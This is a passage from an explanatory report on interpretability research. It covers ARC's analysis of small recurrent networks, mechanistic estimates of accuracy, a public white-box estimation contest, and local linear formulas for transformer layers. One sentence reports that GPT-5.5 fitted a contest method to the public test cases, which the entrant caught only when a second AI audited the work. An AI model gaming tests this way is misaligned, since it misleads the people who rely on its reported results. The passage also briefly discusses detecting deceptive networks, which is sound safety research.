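The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. Each unit has a recurrent weight of −1 from itself and +1 from the other unit. After two numbers, A holds ReLU(x1 − x0) and B holds ReLU(x0 − x1). With output weights of +1 and −1, Δ is 2·(x0 − x1), which always has the right sign.

### Thirty-two parameters: using symmetry

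The same counting method gives at most 110 cells for the four-unit network. ARC thought that checking piece by piece was not enough on its own here, and used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

In the hand-built two-unit network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of A and B and reverses the sign of Δ. Anything proved for positive x0 therefore carries over to negative x0, which halves the casework. The three-number task is also symmetric under sign reversal, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle when every sign is reversed.

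A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so relying on each one saves computation but adds some error. ARC produced two estimates of the four-unit network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both were about as efficient as running the network on random inputs. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smaller one. ARC also hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

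### 432 parameters: running maximums

With up to 10^31 cells, nobody can check the 16-unit network piece by piece. ARC looked instead for small groups of neurons that mostly ignore the others. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 form such a group, and their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1. Writing n2 and n4 for their current values, the updates are approximately

new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)

new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

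A simple identity explains what these updates compute:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For any numbers a and b, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, because both sides equal a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. In the toy network, for example, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = max(x1, x2) − x2.

Let m be n2 + n4 before the update. ReLU outputs are never negative, so neuron 2 becomes m. By the identity, neuron 4 becomes max(x, m) − m, so the new values add up to max(x, m). Since m starts at 0, n2 + n4 is always the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

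Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)

new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

The same identity shows that neurons 7, 6 and 1 each hold a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. All three maxima also include 0 as a candidate. The table shows the values of all five neurons on the example sequence, using the rounded weights.

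| New number | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the last row, n7 is 0.4 and n6 is 0. They differ because neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, which lowers the maximum to 0.8. Leaving out any other number would not change the maximum. A full set of these leave-one-out maximums therefore identifies the largest number and gives the value of the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten maximums, and it is right 99% of the time.

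These neurons are far simpler than one would expect from the number of cells. After ten numbers, neuron 2 is approximately the largest of 0 and the first nine numbers. Describing it in terms of the original numbers takes ten formulas, each with at most one term. The formula "0" applies to 1 in 512 input sequences, and each of the other nine applies to about 11%. If formulas can also use a running maximum, one formula covers every sequence.

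ARC's analysis does not get much further than these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, so they don't separate into small groups. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Rounding the weights introduces errors that are more serious for neurons that depend on several others, and ARC did not track these errors.

### A reader's formula for four neurons

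ARC published the network with an open challenge, and readers on the forum LessWrong took it up. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The target was each neuron's recurrent input, which is its pre-activation without the contribution of the new number. The reader's formula is

recurrent input ≈ a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M arrived. Each neuron has its own pair of coefficients for each δ.

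For three of the four neurons, ARC's rounded weights give a special case of this formula. If M is positive, the coefficients are all 0 or 1, and the recurrent inputs are as follows.

| Neuron | M has just arrived (δ = 0) | M arrived one step earlier (δ = 1) | M arrived before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | M | M | M |
| 6 | max(S, 0) | M | M |
| 1 | M | max(S, 0) | M |

At the end of the example sequence, M is 1.2, S is 0.8 and δ is 1. Neuron 1's next recurrent input is 1.2 + 0 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.8, which matches the table. The reader's version lets the coefficients take any value and also covers neuron 8.

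This local formula has one region for each value of δ, and a reader can find the right region from the inputs alone by locating the largest number and counting back to it. The network last uses its recurrent weights after nine numbers. At that point δ has nine equally likely values, so each region holds about 11% of inputs, and together the regions cover every input. The max(S, 0) term splits each region further, but this matters mainly at the start, because S is negative for three-quarters of inputs after two numbers and for only 2% after nine.

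The formula uses two variables, while the exact calculation uses 16 hidden values. But the formula has 72 coefficients, two for each of four neurons at each of nine values of δ, which is more than the 64 recurrent weights feeding those neurons. The reader reports that the coefficients change with δ in regular patterns, so a short rule for those patterns might make the description much shorter.

The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.992 overall and about 0.95 on some subsets. The lower R² could mean that the formula is less accurate on those subsets or just that the target varies less there. Telling which requires the absolute errors, which would also give the share of inputs on which the formula is within a given tolerance.

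The formula's main omission is the position of S, the second-largest number. The network has to output that position, but δ gives only the position of the largest number. The reader acknowledged this gap, and also acknowledged having only a partial account of how the weights produce the coefficients and not having studied most of the other neurons. Those neurons can't be ignored, because another commenter in the discussion reported that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy.

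### Fixing the sequence of on/off patterns

Another reader, Keane, tried to describe the whole calculation using the masked product that gives an ordinary ReLU network's exact formulas, with one mask for each time step. This works well because the sequence of masks is fairly stable after a large number arrives, so many inputs can share one linear map.

Keane's calculation tracks only the largest and second-largest numbers and uses a different matrix for each pair of positions. Ten positions give 90 ordered pairs, so each pair covers about 1.1% of sequences. In the matrices for pairs where the largest number comes before the second-largest, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the output scores. When the order is reversed, one direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

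Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large helps distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. The spiral provides a mechanism for remembering position, which the formula in M and S lacks.

However, a description that follows only two numbers can't explain the network's mistakes. According to the same discussion, setting the other eight numbers to zero raises the accuracy from 95.3% to 100%, so all the errors must depend on those eight.

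### Estimating accuracy from the weights

One commenter asked Keane to turn the argument into a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of observing them. ARC's standard for an explanation is that an analyst has to derive the network's performance from its structure, without extrapolating from sample runs. The error rate of 1 in 13,000 for the two-unit network is such an estimate. So is the guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, though it is a very poor one.

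"Mechanistic" has no precise definition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes it as a rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the analyst must not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule applies to the whole network, to its parts, and even to complicated objects built from it.

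ARC judges estimates in two ways, the more practical of which is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 random sequences is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points and takes about 2.9 million multiplications. A competitive mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate using no more computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

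A handful of operations gave an error below 1 in 13,000 for the two-unit network. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to do as well. ARC would consider just matching random sampling on the 16-unit network a major breakthrough.

The other test is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much remains unexplained. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true by luck adds 1 bit, and one that had a 1 in 2^11 chance adds 11. The total includes any surprising facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. For the two-unit network, the second part is close to zero and the first adds up as follows.

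| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four one-unit pieces | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two pieces | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the bits of optimization that training used to select it. It judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The same approach fails for the 16-unit network. Its weights contain 13,824 bits if each is a 32-bit number, and training can't have used more bits than that. Checking up to 10^31 pieces would far exceed this limit, even if each piece added only one bit to the total.

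### Is a good fit enough?

The two-unit network shows why ARC isn't satisfied with a high R². The difference between a0 and a1 causes every mistake the network makes, but it contributes almost nothing to the variance of the scores. If we replace both coefficients with their average in the two pieces where both units are on, the scores barely change and R² stays extremely high. But the simplified formula is always right, so it predicts an error rate of zero.

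ARC's concern with rare errors comes from AI safety. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scheme for training a model to avoid catastrophic outputs by searching for inputs that produce them. Winer hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically even if no sample has shown such a failure. A formula fitted to samples helps little with this, however well it fits them.

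Winer also objects to studying neurons one at a time. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but a network of them could still be, because deception would lie in how the parts interact. An analysis therefore has to divide the network into parts that are simple and that can't combine to produce a bad result. Formulas for separate neurons meet only the first condition.

These are good reasons not to treat a well-fitting formula as a safety guarantee, but weaker reasons not to look for such a formula. ARC's formulas for neurons 2 and 4 come from the weights rather than from samples, so their only departure from the strict standard is the unmeasured rounding error. They also led to a hand-built network that performs better than the trained one. ARC expects that a successful estimate for the 16-unit network would have to combine this kind of analysis with symmetry-based casework, mostly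 carried out by an algorithm.

The two kinds of explanation also serve different purposes. A mechanistic estimate may be a long automated calculation that nobody reads, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability". A short formula lets a person see what a neuron usually computes. For that purpose, the most useful next step would be to replace the four neurons with the reader's formula and check whether the network still gives the same answers.

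### From trained networks to random ones

ARC's more recent results concern networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of an untrained ReLU network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

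In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) then invited the public to improve on the method. Contestants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates each neuron's average output on normally distributed inputs, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling but allowed any method.

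The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower to give other methods a better chance. That phase closed on October 17, 2026, with the winners due on November 15.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's AI-assisted summary of the published entries, gives more detail. The contest's own sampling baseline had a mean squared error of about 6.5 × 10^-7. Several teams reached about 2 × 10^-7 by running the network on 66,048 carefully spaced directions instead of random ones. The leading entry reached 3.6 × 10^-8 with a method its author had not published. One purely analytic entry cut the error of an ARC-style calculation by 77%, but was still about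 eight times worse than the evenly spaced directions on the same networks.

Whether an analytic method is more accurate than plain sampling depends on the network's shape. In jamesrahenry's tests, the two were about equally accurate at the first phase's dimensions. With 12 layers, the analytic method was more accurate at every width, and the wider the network, the deeper it could be before sampling matched its accuracy.

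One team of entrants measured how far random inputs were from the nearest boundary where a unit switches on or off. The median distance was 0.00011, while a typical input is at a distance of 16 from the origin, so the cells are far too small to use one by one. Another entrant found that ignoring units that were on for fewer than about 16 of 1,024 trial inputs doubled the error. A description that covers the usual on/off states can therefore miss states with a large effect on the average.

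AI systems did much of the work in the contest. One entrant who submitted an 82-page report said they had not written or edited any code themselves. In another case, GPT-5.5 fitted its method to the public test cases, and the entrant discovered this only when a second AI model audited the work.

AI has also changed ARC's theoretical program. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as random sampling. Sampling's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC had hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better than sampling by keeping this sum finite.

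*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, which Hilton and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle. ARC had wanted the stronger conjecture as a formal stand-in for the vague word "mechanistic", because AI systems are much better at pursuing exactly defined goals. Beating sampling would have been an imperfect stand-in anyway, since carefully spaced sample points often do so without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now regard the person-year they spent on the problem as a strategic mistake, because AI was predictably likely to solve it soon. They have shifted effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for more capable AI systems.

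## Local formulas in the early layers of language models

The transformers behind most language models, unlike ARC's small ReLU networks, have no cells where the output is exactly affine, so a formula that covers more than one input can only approximate what the model computes. As in ReLU networks, the first layer is the easiest place to start.

### What a transformer has instead of cells

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers. Each list starts as the sum of two lists from lookup tables, one for the token (its embedding) and one for its position. Every layer then adds to the list twice. First, attention heads add information from the current token and earlier ones. Then a feed-forward network of ordinary neurons adds a function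 of the current token's list alone.

Three operations in these layers are neither linear nor piecewise linear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles each one by fixing part of it at its value for a given input.

| Operation | What it computes | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | the list divided by its typical size | the size |
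| SiLU, an activation function | x × σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | a weighted average over tokens | the weights |

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A ReLU's multiplier is constant within a cell, but SiLU's changes whenever x does. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar smooth function.

Suppose the toy network used SiLU instead of ReLU. At (0.5, 0.25), its output would be 0.650. The two multipliers there are 0.679 and 0.562, and freezing them gives the formula 1.24·x1 + 0.12·x2. The tangent instead uses the network's derivatives at that point and gives 1.47·x1 + 0.22·x2 − 0.14. Both formulas match the network's output at that point. At (0.6, 0.25), the network gives 0.801, the tangent 0.797 and the frozen formula 0.774.

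With ReLUs, the frozen formula and the tangent are both 2·x1, which is exact throughout the right-hand cell. With SiLU, the two formulas differ, and neither is exact throughout a region. The frozen formula splits the output at one input into contributions from its sources, while the tangent approximates how the output responds to a small change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that, for single transformer layers, the tangent's error is about 5% for small changes.

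*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes a whole model in this way and reproduces its output for a given prompt almost exactly. The paper treats nearby inputs as less important for language models because a prompt can contain only real tokens, not points between them. But a formula for one prompt has almost no coverage. To describe the model more generally, an analyst has to find formulas that stay roughly the same across many prompts.

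### Why the first layer is the most tractable

The first layer's input depends only on which token is at each position. An analyst can therefore compute in advance what each head would pass on from each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is an attention-weighted sum of these known quantities, divided by one normalization factor. By the second layer, the input at each position also includes the output of 3,072 first-layer neurons, which can depend on all the text up to that position.

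The remaining difficulty is the attention weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes the weight that a first-layer head gives to the token at position i as

weight_i = pos_i × content_i / (sum over all positions j of pos_j × content_j)

The positional part, pos_i, is the weight that position i would get if all the tokens were identical. The content part measures how strongly the head favors the token at that position. This separation is slightly inaccurate because normalization mixes token and position, but the error typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

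The model's weights determine the numerator for each token separately. The denominator depends on all the tokens, which prevents the formula from being linear. But the positional parts add up to 1, so the denominator is a weighted average of the content parts, and an average over many tokens tends to be stable. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the denominator's variance would be proportional to the sum of the squared positional parts. That sum is 1/5 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 5 tokens and 1/500 for one that spreads it over 500, so the denominator's standard deviation is ten times smaller for the second head.

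Gibson found six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. He ran one ordinary "calibration text" through the model, recorded each head's denominator, and used those values as constants for every other text. He also replaced the six heads' similar positional patterns with a single typical one. The heads' combined contribution to neuron j is then approximately

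sum over positions i of pos_i × c_j(token at i)

where c_j gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed number. The six heads together compute a weighted word count, in which nearby words matter more than distant ones.

### Finding neurons from their word lists

The numbers c_j show what a neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the highest include those for "colour", "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and the lowest include those for "color", "mom", "Texas" and "GOP". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so searching that text for strong activations would have missed it.

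To find other such neurons, Gibson ranked neurons by the size of their 20th-largest token contribution, so that a neuron would not qualify because of one or two odd tokens. The method found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text, including ones for astronomy, religious texts, computer code and role-playing games. All the experiments took less than ten minutes in total on one modest graphics processor.

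The published list is filtered, so it is tidier than the full set of neurons. Gibson used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to label the neurons and leave out any whose top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. He also excluded several that seemed to encode social stereotypes. He reports that most neurons above his threshold correspond to a topic.

On 1,000 random web texts, the formula's median R² was about 0.86. The median correlation was 0.9485, or 0.90 when squared. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.90 suggests that part of the error is systematic and that an analyst could correct it.

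These scores apply only to the contribution of six heads to a neuron's pre-activation, leaving out the other heads and the current token. Gibson also replaced the current token with "the", so the region is texts in which the current word is "the". The attention patterns depend only weakly on that word, however, and an analyst can repeat the calculation for others. Each formula has about 50,000 terms, of which a reader sees perhaps 50 at either end. The formula is readable because the terms at each end share an obvious theme.

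The formula is least accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", because some heads give these words more weight, so their proportion affects the heads' denominators. It consistently underestimates the contribution to the religion neuron when the text is the Bible. Computer code also has unusual denominators. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the relevant domain, or sorting texts into clusters with similar denominators and giving each cluster its own constants. Each cluster would then be a region in the sense used here, with its own linear formula.

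The method works for models that add position to the embedding, as GPT-2 does, and for some other designs. It is hard to apply to models that use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), such as Pythia and Llama. In those models, an attention head may score one word above another at some distances and below it at others, so a word does not have a single content score.

### Linearizing a feed-forward layer at one input

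Gibson's formula stops before the neurons' activation function. To continue through it, an analyst can take the tangent of the feed-forward layer at a chosen input x0. If w is a direction in the layer's output that represents something of interest, then

w·MLP(x) ≈ w·MLP(x0) + g·(x − x0), where g = w W2 D W1

MLP(x) is the feed-forward layer's output, W1 and W2 are its weights, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at each neuron. With ReLUs, D is the cell's mask. Multiplying g by each token's embedding gives a list of the tokens that raise or lower the target, similar to Gibson's lists.

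In 2024, researchers used linear formulas to analyze features that a sparse autoencoder had learned in transformers with one and two layers. In the one-layer model, one feature responded to the word "is" in passages about religion or politics. The linear formula separated the contribution of the word from that of the context. The current token contributed most for forms of the verb "to be", and one attention head contributed most for words such as "soul", "mythology" and "Divine".

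Another feature's strongest activations in ordinary text suggested that it responded only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. But its formula also gave a high score to a Hindi character, and the feature activated weakly when the researchers put that character in a prompt.

The linear approximation was inaccurate for a feature that responds to the ending of words like "doesn't". It implied that attention had little effect on the feature's score, but replacing the attention output with its value from a different prompt changed the score by 1.12. The researchers also added the vector g, computed on a strongly activating input, to the layer's input for five other words.

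| Last word of the prompt | Score before | Score after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

The increase for "dont", which already activates the feature, is about twice the increase for "testing". If the layer were linear, all five increases would be the same.

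The researchers tested where such a formula might hold in the two-layer model by computing g on 48 inputs and comparing the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 inputs that activated the feature most, 0.31 among the other 24, and 0.11 between the two groups. One averaged formula could therefore work for the inputs that activate the feature strongly. However, a reader has to know the feature's value before knowing whether the formula applies.

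Holding the normalization scale fixed made the formulas more consistent for some features, but for one feature the formulas no longer agreed with direct tests. In the two-layer model, writing a second-layer feature in terms of first-layer features produced 512 substantial terms, so linearizing the layer did not make the description short.

### How well one linear formula fits at each depth

An analyst can fit a single affine formula to a feed-forward layer across all inputs, instead of using a tangent at one input. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for every layer of three small language models, each with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The table shows the R² on held-out text for some of the layers.

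| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ninth | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Last | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The models show no common trend with depth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same activation function and width, yet their second layers score 0.95 and 0.45. Each model's pattern was nearly the same on encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, so it seems to come from what the model learned.

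A single direction accounts for almost all of the R² of 0.996 in GPT-2's third layer, as with the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. The median R² for individual outputs in that layer is only 0.16. The median is much higher in the first layers, at 0.63 in GPT-2, 0.89 in Pythia-160m and 0.68 in llama-160m.

Even so, first-layer errors can be very damaging. Replacing the first feed-forward layer with its linear formula raised perplexity by only 2.6 in GPT-2, but by 52 in Pythia-160m and 76 in llama-160m, whose normal perplexity is about 41. Whipp attributes this to later layers being sensitive to small early changes. A first layer that is easy to describe can therefore still need a very accurate formula.

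The measured R² also depends on the fitting method. Whipp solved for the best linear map exactly and got an R² of 0.95 on GPT-2's second layer. When he trained the map by gradient descent instead, R² reached only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. An analyst who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the layer was highly nonlinear.

These results may not extend to larger models. In two layers of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the linear formula had an R² of 0.04 to 0.07, and for the median output it did worse than a constant.

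In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear formulas to whole layers, including attention. In Mistral 7B, R² rose steadily through the five layers he lists, from 0.17 in the first to 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2, it was about 0.95 throughout. Salfati concludes that Mistral's early layers build features nonlinearly and its late layers refine them almost linearly.

A simpler possible reason for the low score in the first layer is that Salfati's formula for each token uses only that token's own list of numbers. In Mistral's first layer, that list identifies the token and contains nothing about the surrounding text, so the formula cannot predict what attention brings in from other tokens, even if attention combines them linearly. In later layers, the list already contains some of that context. Gibson's formula avoids the problem by including the surrounding tokens. Salfati also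 calculates R² without subtracting the average, apparently on the same text he used for fitting, and both can inflate it.

His replacement tests are more informative. Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear formula raised perplexity by only 1.71, but when he replaced five layers one after another, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement slightly changed the inputs to the other layers, so formulas fitted to the original inputs no longer applied.

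*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computes each layer's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) on many inputs and measures how well the matrices agree, rather than fitting one formula to all the inputs. Agreement was about 0.8 in early and late layers and weaker in the middle by one measure, and around 0.5 at most depths by another. This is encouraging for finding a few formulas that cover many inputs in an early layer, but similar derivatives do not guarantee similar outputs.

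### Polynomials without regions

When a single linear formula fits poorly, an analyst can also try a quadratic one. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculate the best linear or quadratic approximation to a feed-forward layer from its weights, without running the layer on data. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

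For a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, the best linear formula has coefficients W2 P W1, where P is a diagonal matrix containing the share of inputs on which each unit is on. The formula for a cell has the same coefficients, except that the mask's 0s and 1s replace these shares. If x1 and x2 in the toy network are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each unit is on half the time, so the coefficients are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), which is (1, 0). The best linear formula is x1 + 1.13, with an R² of 0.73.

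Allowing squares and products gives

z ≈ x1 + 0.28·(x1² + x2²) + 0.56

This raises R² to 0.97 with three terms and no regions. But the formula is still inaccurate where the units switch. At the origin, for example, the network gives 0 and the formula gives 0.56.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that classifies MNIST digits. On artificial inputs that imitate the digits, the quadratic formula explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output. The linear formula fitted well early in training but much worse later, while the quadratic formula's fit changed little. They also used the linear formula to choose four directions to erase from real test images. Erasing them cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, so the network does use those directions.

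A full quadratic formula is far longer than the formula for any single cell. With 784 pixels, it can have 307,720 squares and products. Belrose and Rigg summarize these by extracting the most important patterns as pictures.

They left transformers to future work, and Whipp's results suggest that quadratic terms may not help much there. When he added them to his linear formulas for all 36 feed-forward layers, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. His quadratic terms could use only 16 combinations of inputs, so a fuller version might do better.

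### Learning the regions and formulas together

Another option is to train a replacement for the layer that contains many linear maps and a rule for when each one applies. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, described such a method at Anthropic in 2025. The replacement's output is

sum over t of φ(e_t·x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

Each t is one transform, with U_t V_t as its linear map and the factor in front as its gate. The map has low rank, so V_t compresses the input to a few values and U_t builds the output from them. Training makes the whole sum approximate the original layer while pushing each gate to zero on most inputs.

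The parts correspond roughly to those of a local formula.

| Local formula | Mixture of transforms | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Region | inputs that open a gate | several gates can be open at once, and their outputs add up |
| Term count | rank of the map | a low-rank map can still use every input |
| R² | reconstruction error | the size of the error alone does not show how much variance it leaves |

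The second row leaves out a large difference in length. In a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, a map of rank 32 would contain 49,152 numbers. A more basic difference is that a region either applies or does not, while an open gate multiplies its map by a strength that varies with the input. If a gate is ReLU(x1) and its map is 2·x1, the output for positive x1 is 2·x1², which is a curve. The mixture is therefore linear only if an analyst holds the gates' strengths fixed.

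Lindsey and colleagues compared their mixtures with transcoders, which imitate a layer using a very large number of neurons, with only a few active at once. Transcoders tend to break a computation into tiny pieces. For addition, they had learned separate units for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", whereas a few linear maps might capture the general rule.

The best mixtures used a few transforms of rank 512 and progressively more of lower rank, down to 32. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures achieved a better trade-off between error and number of active parts than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a different, 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians, which describe how outputs respond to small changes in the input, also matched the original layer's more closely than the transcoders' did.

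The comparison of errors favors the mixtures, however, because it counts each active transform as one part. An active transcoder neuron contributes a map of rank 1, while a single transform can contribute one of rank 512. The two replacements had the same number of parameters in total, but a mixture can use far more of them on a given input. Its description of that input may therefore be longer, even with fewer parts.

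People can often tell which inputs open a gate. Gates in early layers tend to respond to particular tokens, and those in later layers to broader context. One gate opened on periods and another on Spanish text. It is harder to tell what a transform does once its gate opens. Lindsey and colleagues listed the features each transform connects but found the lists difficult to interpret. They had more success tracing the transforms through the calculation for a single prompt, though some transforms still had no clear role. They describe the work as preliminary.

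*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) objects more broadly that the parts of such a replacement are hard to trace back to the model's own weights, because the replacement has a different mathematical form from the original layer. This makes it difficult to edit the model predictably or to know whether the description will hold on a different kind of text.

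### Building the gates into the model

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the language model with gated linear maps from the start. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each feed-forward layer with a very large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a gating network scores the neurons and selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer's output is

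sum over the selected neurons of g_i × w_i^out × (w_i^in·x)

where g_i is the neuron's score, w_i^in contains its input weights and w_i^out its output weights. With the scores fixed, this is a linear map of rank at most eight. The full layer adds up several such groups. As with Anthropic's mixtures, the scores change with the input, so choosing the same eight neurons for two tokens does not mean that both get the same map.

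Schug compared the design with standard feed-forward layers and other sparse designs, using the same amount of training computation for each. Its perplexity was competitive at every budget he tried, in models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Adding an activation function to the neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, so selecting the neurons seems to provide all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

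Schug then studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The scores identify each token's map, so he could search for tokens with similar maps. The map for "dog" was close to those for other animals, and the map for "Max" to those for other names. For "wore", even the nearest maps were fairly distant and had no obvious connection. These groups resemble regions, but a reader finds them by looking up examples, without a short rule for which tokens belong.

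He also tested whether the maps affect which facts the model retrieves. In prompts such as "The turtle was", he replaced the scores with those from a prompt about a different noun and measured how far the prediction moved toward that noun's adjective. The effects were moderate, and they were larger when he changed the scores at the noun than at the last word. The second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but changing all the layers together had a much larger effect, so a formula for one layer captures only part of how the model retrieves a fact.
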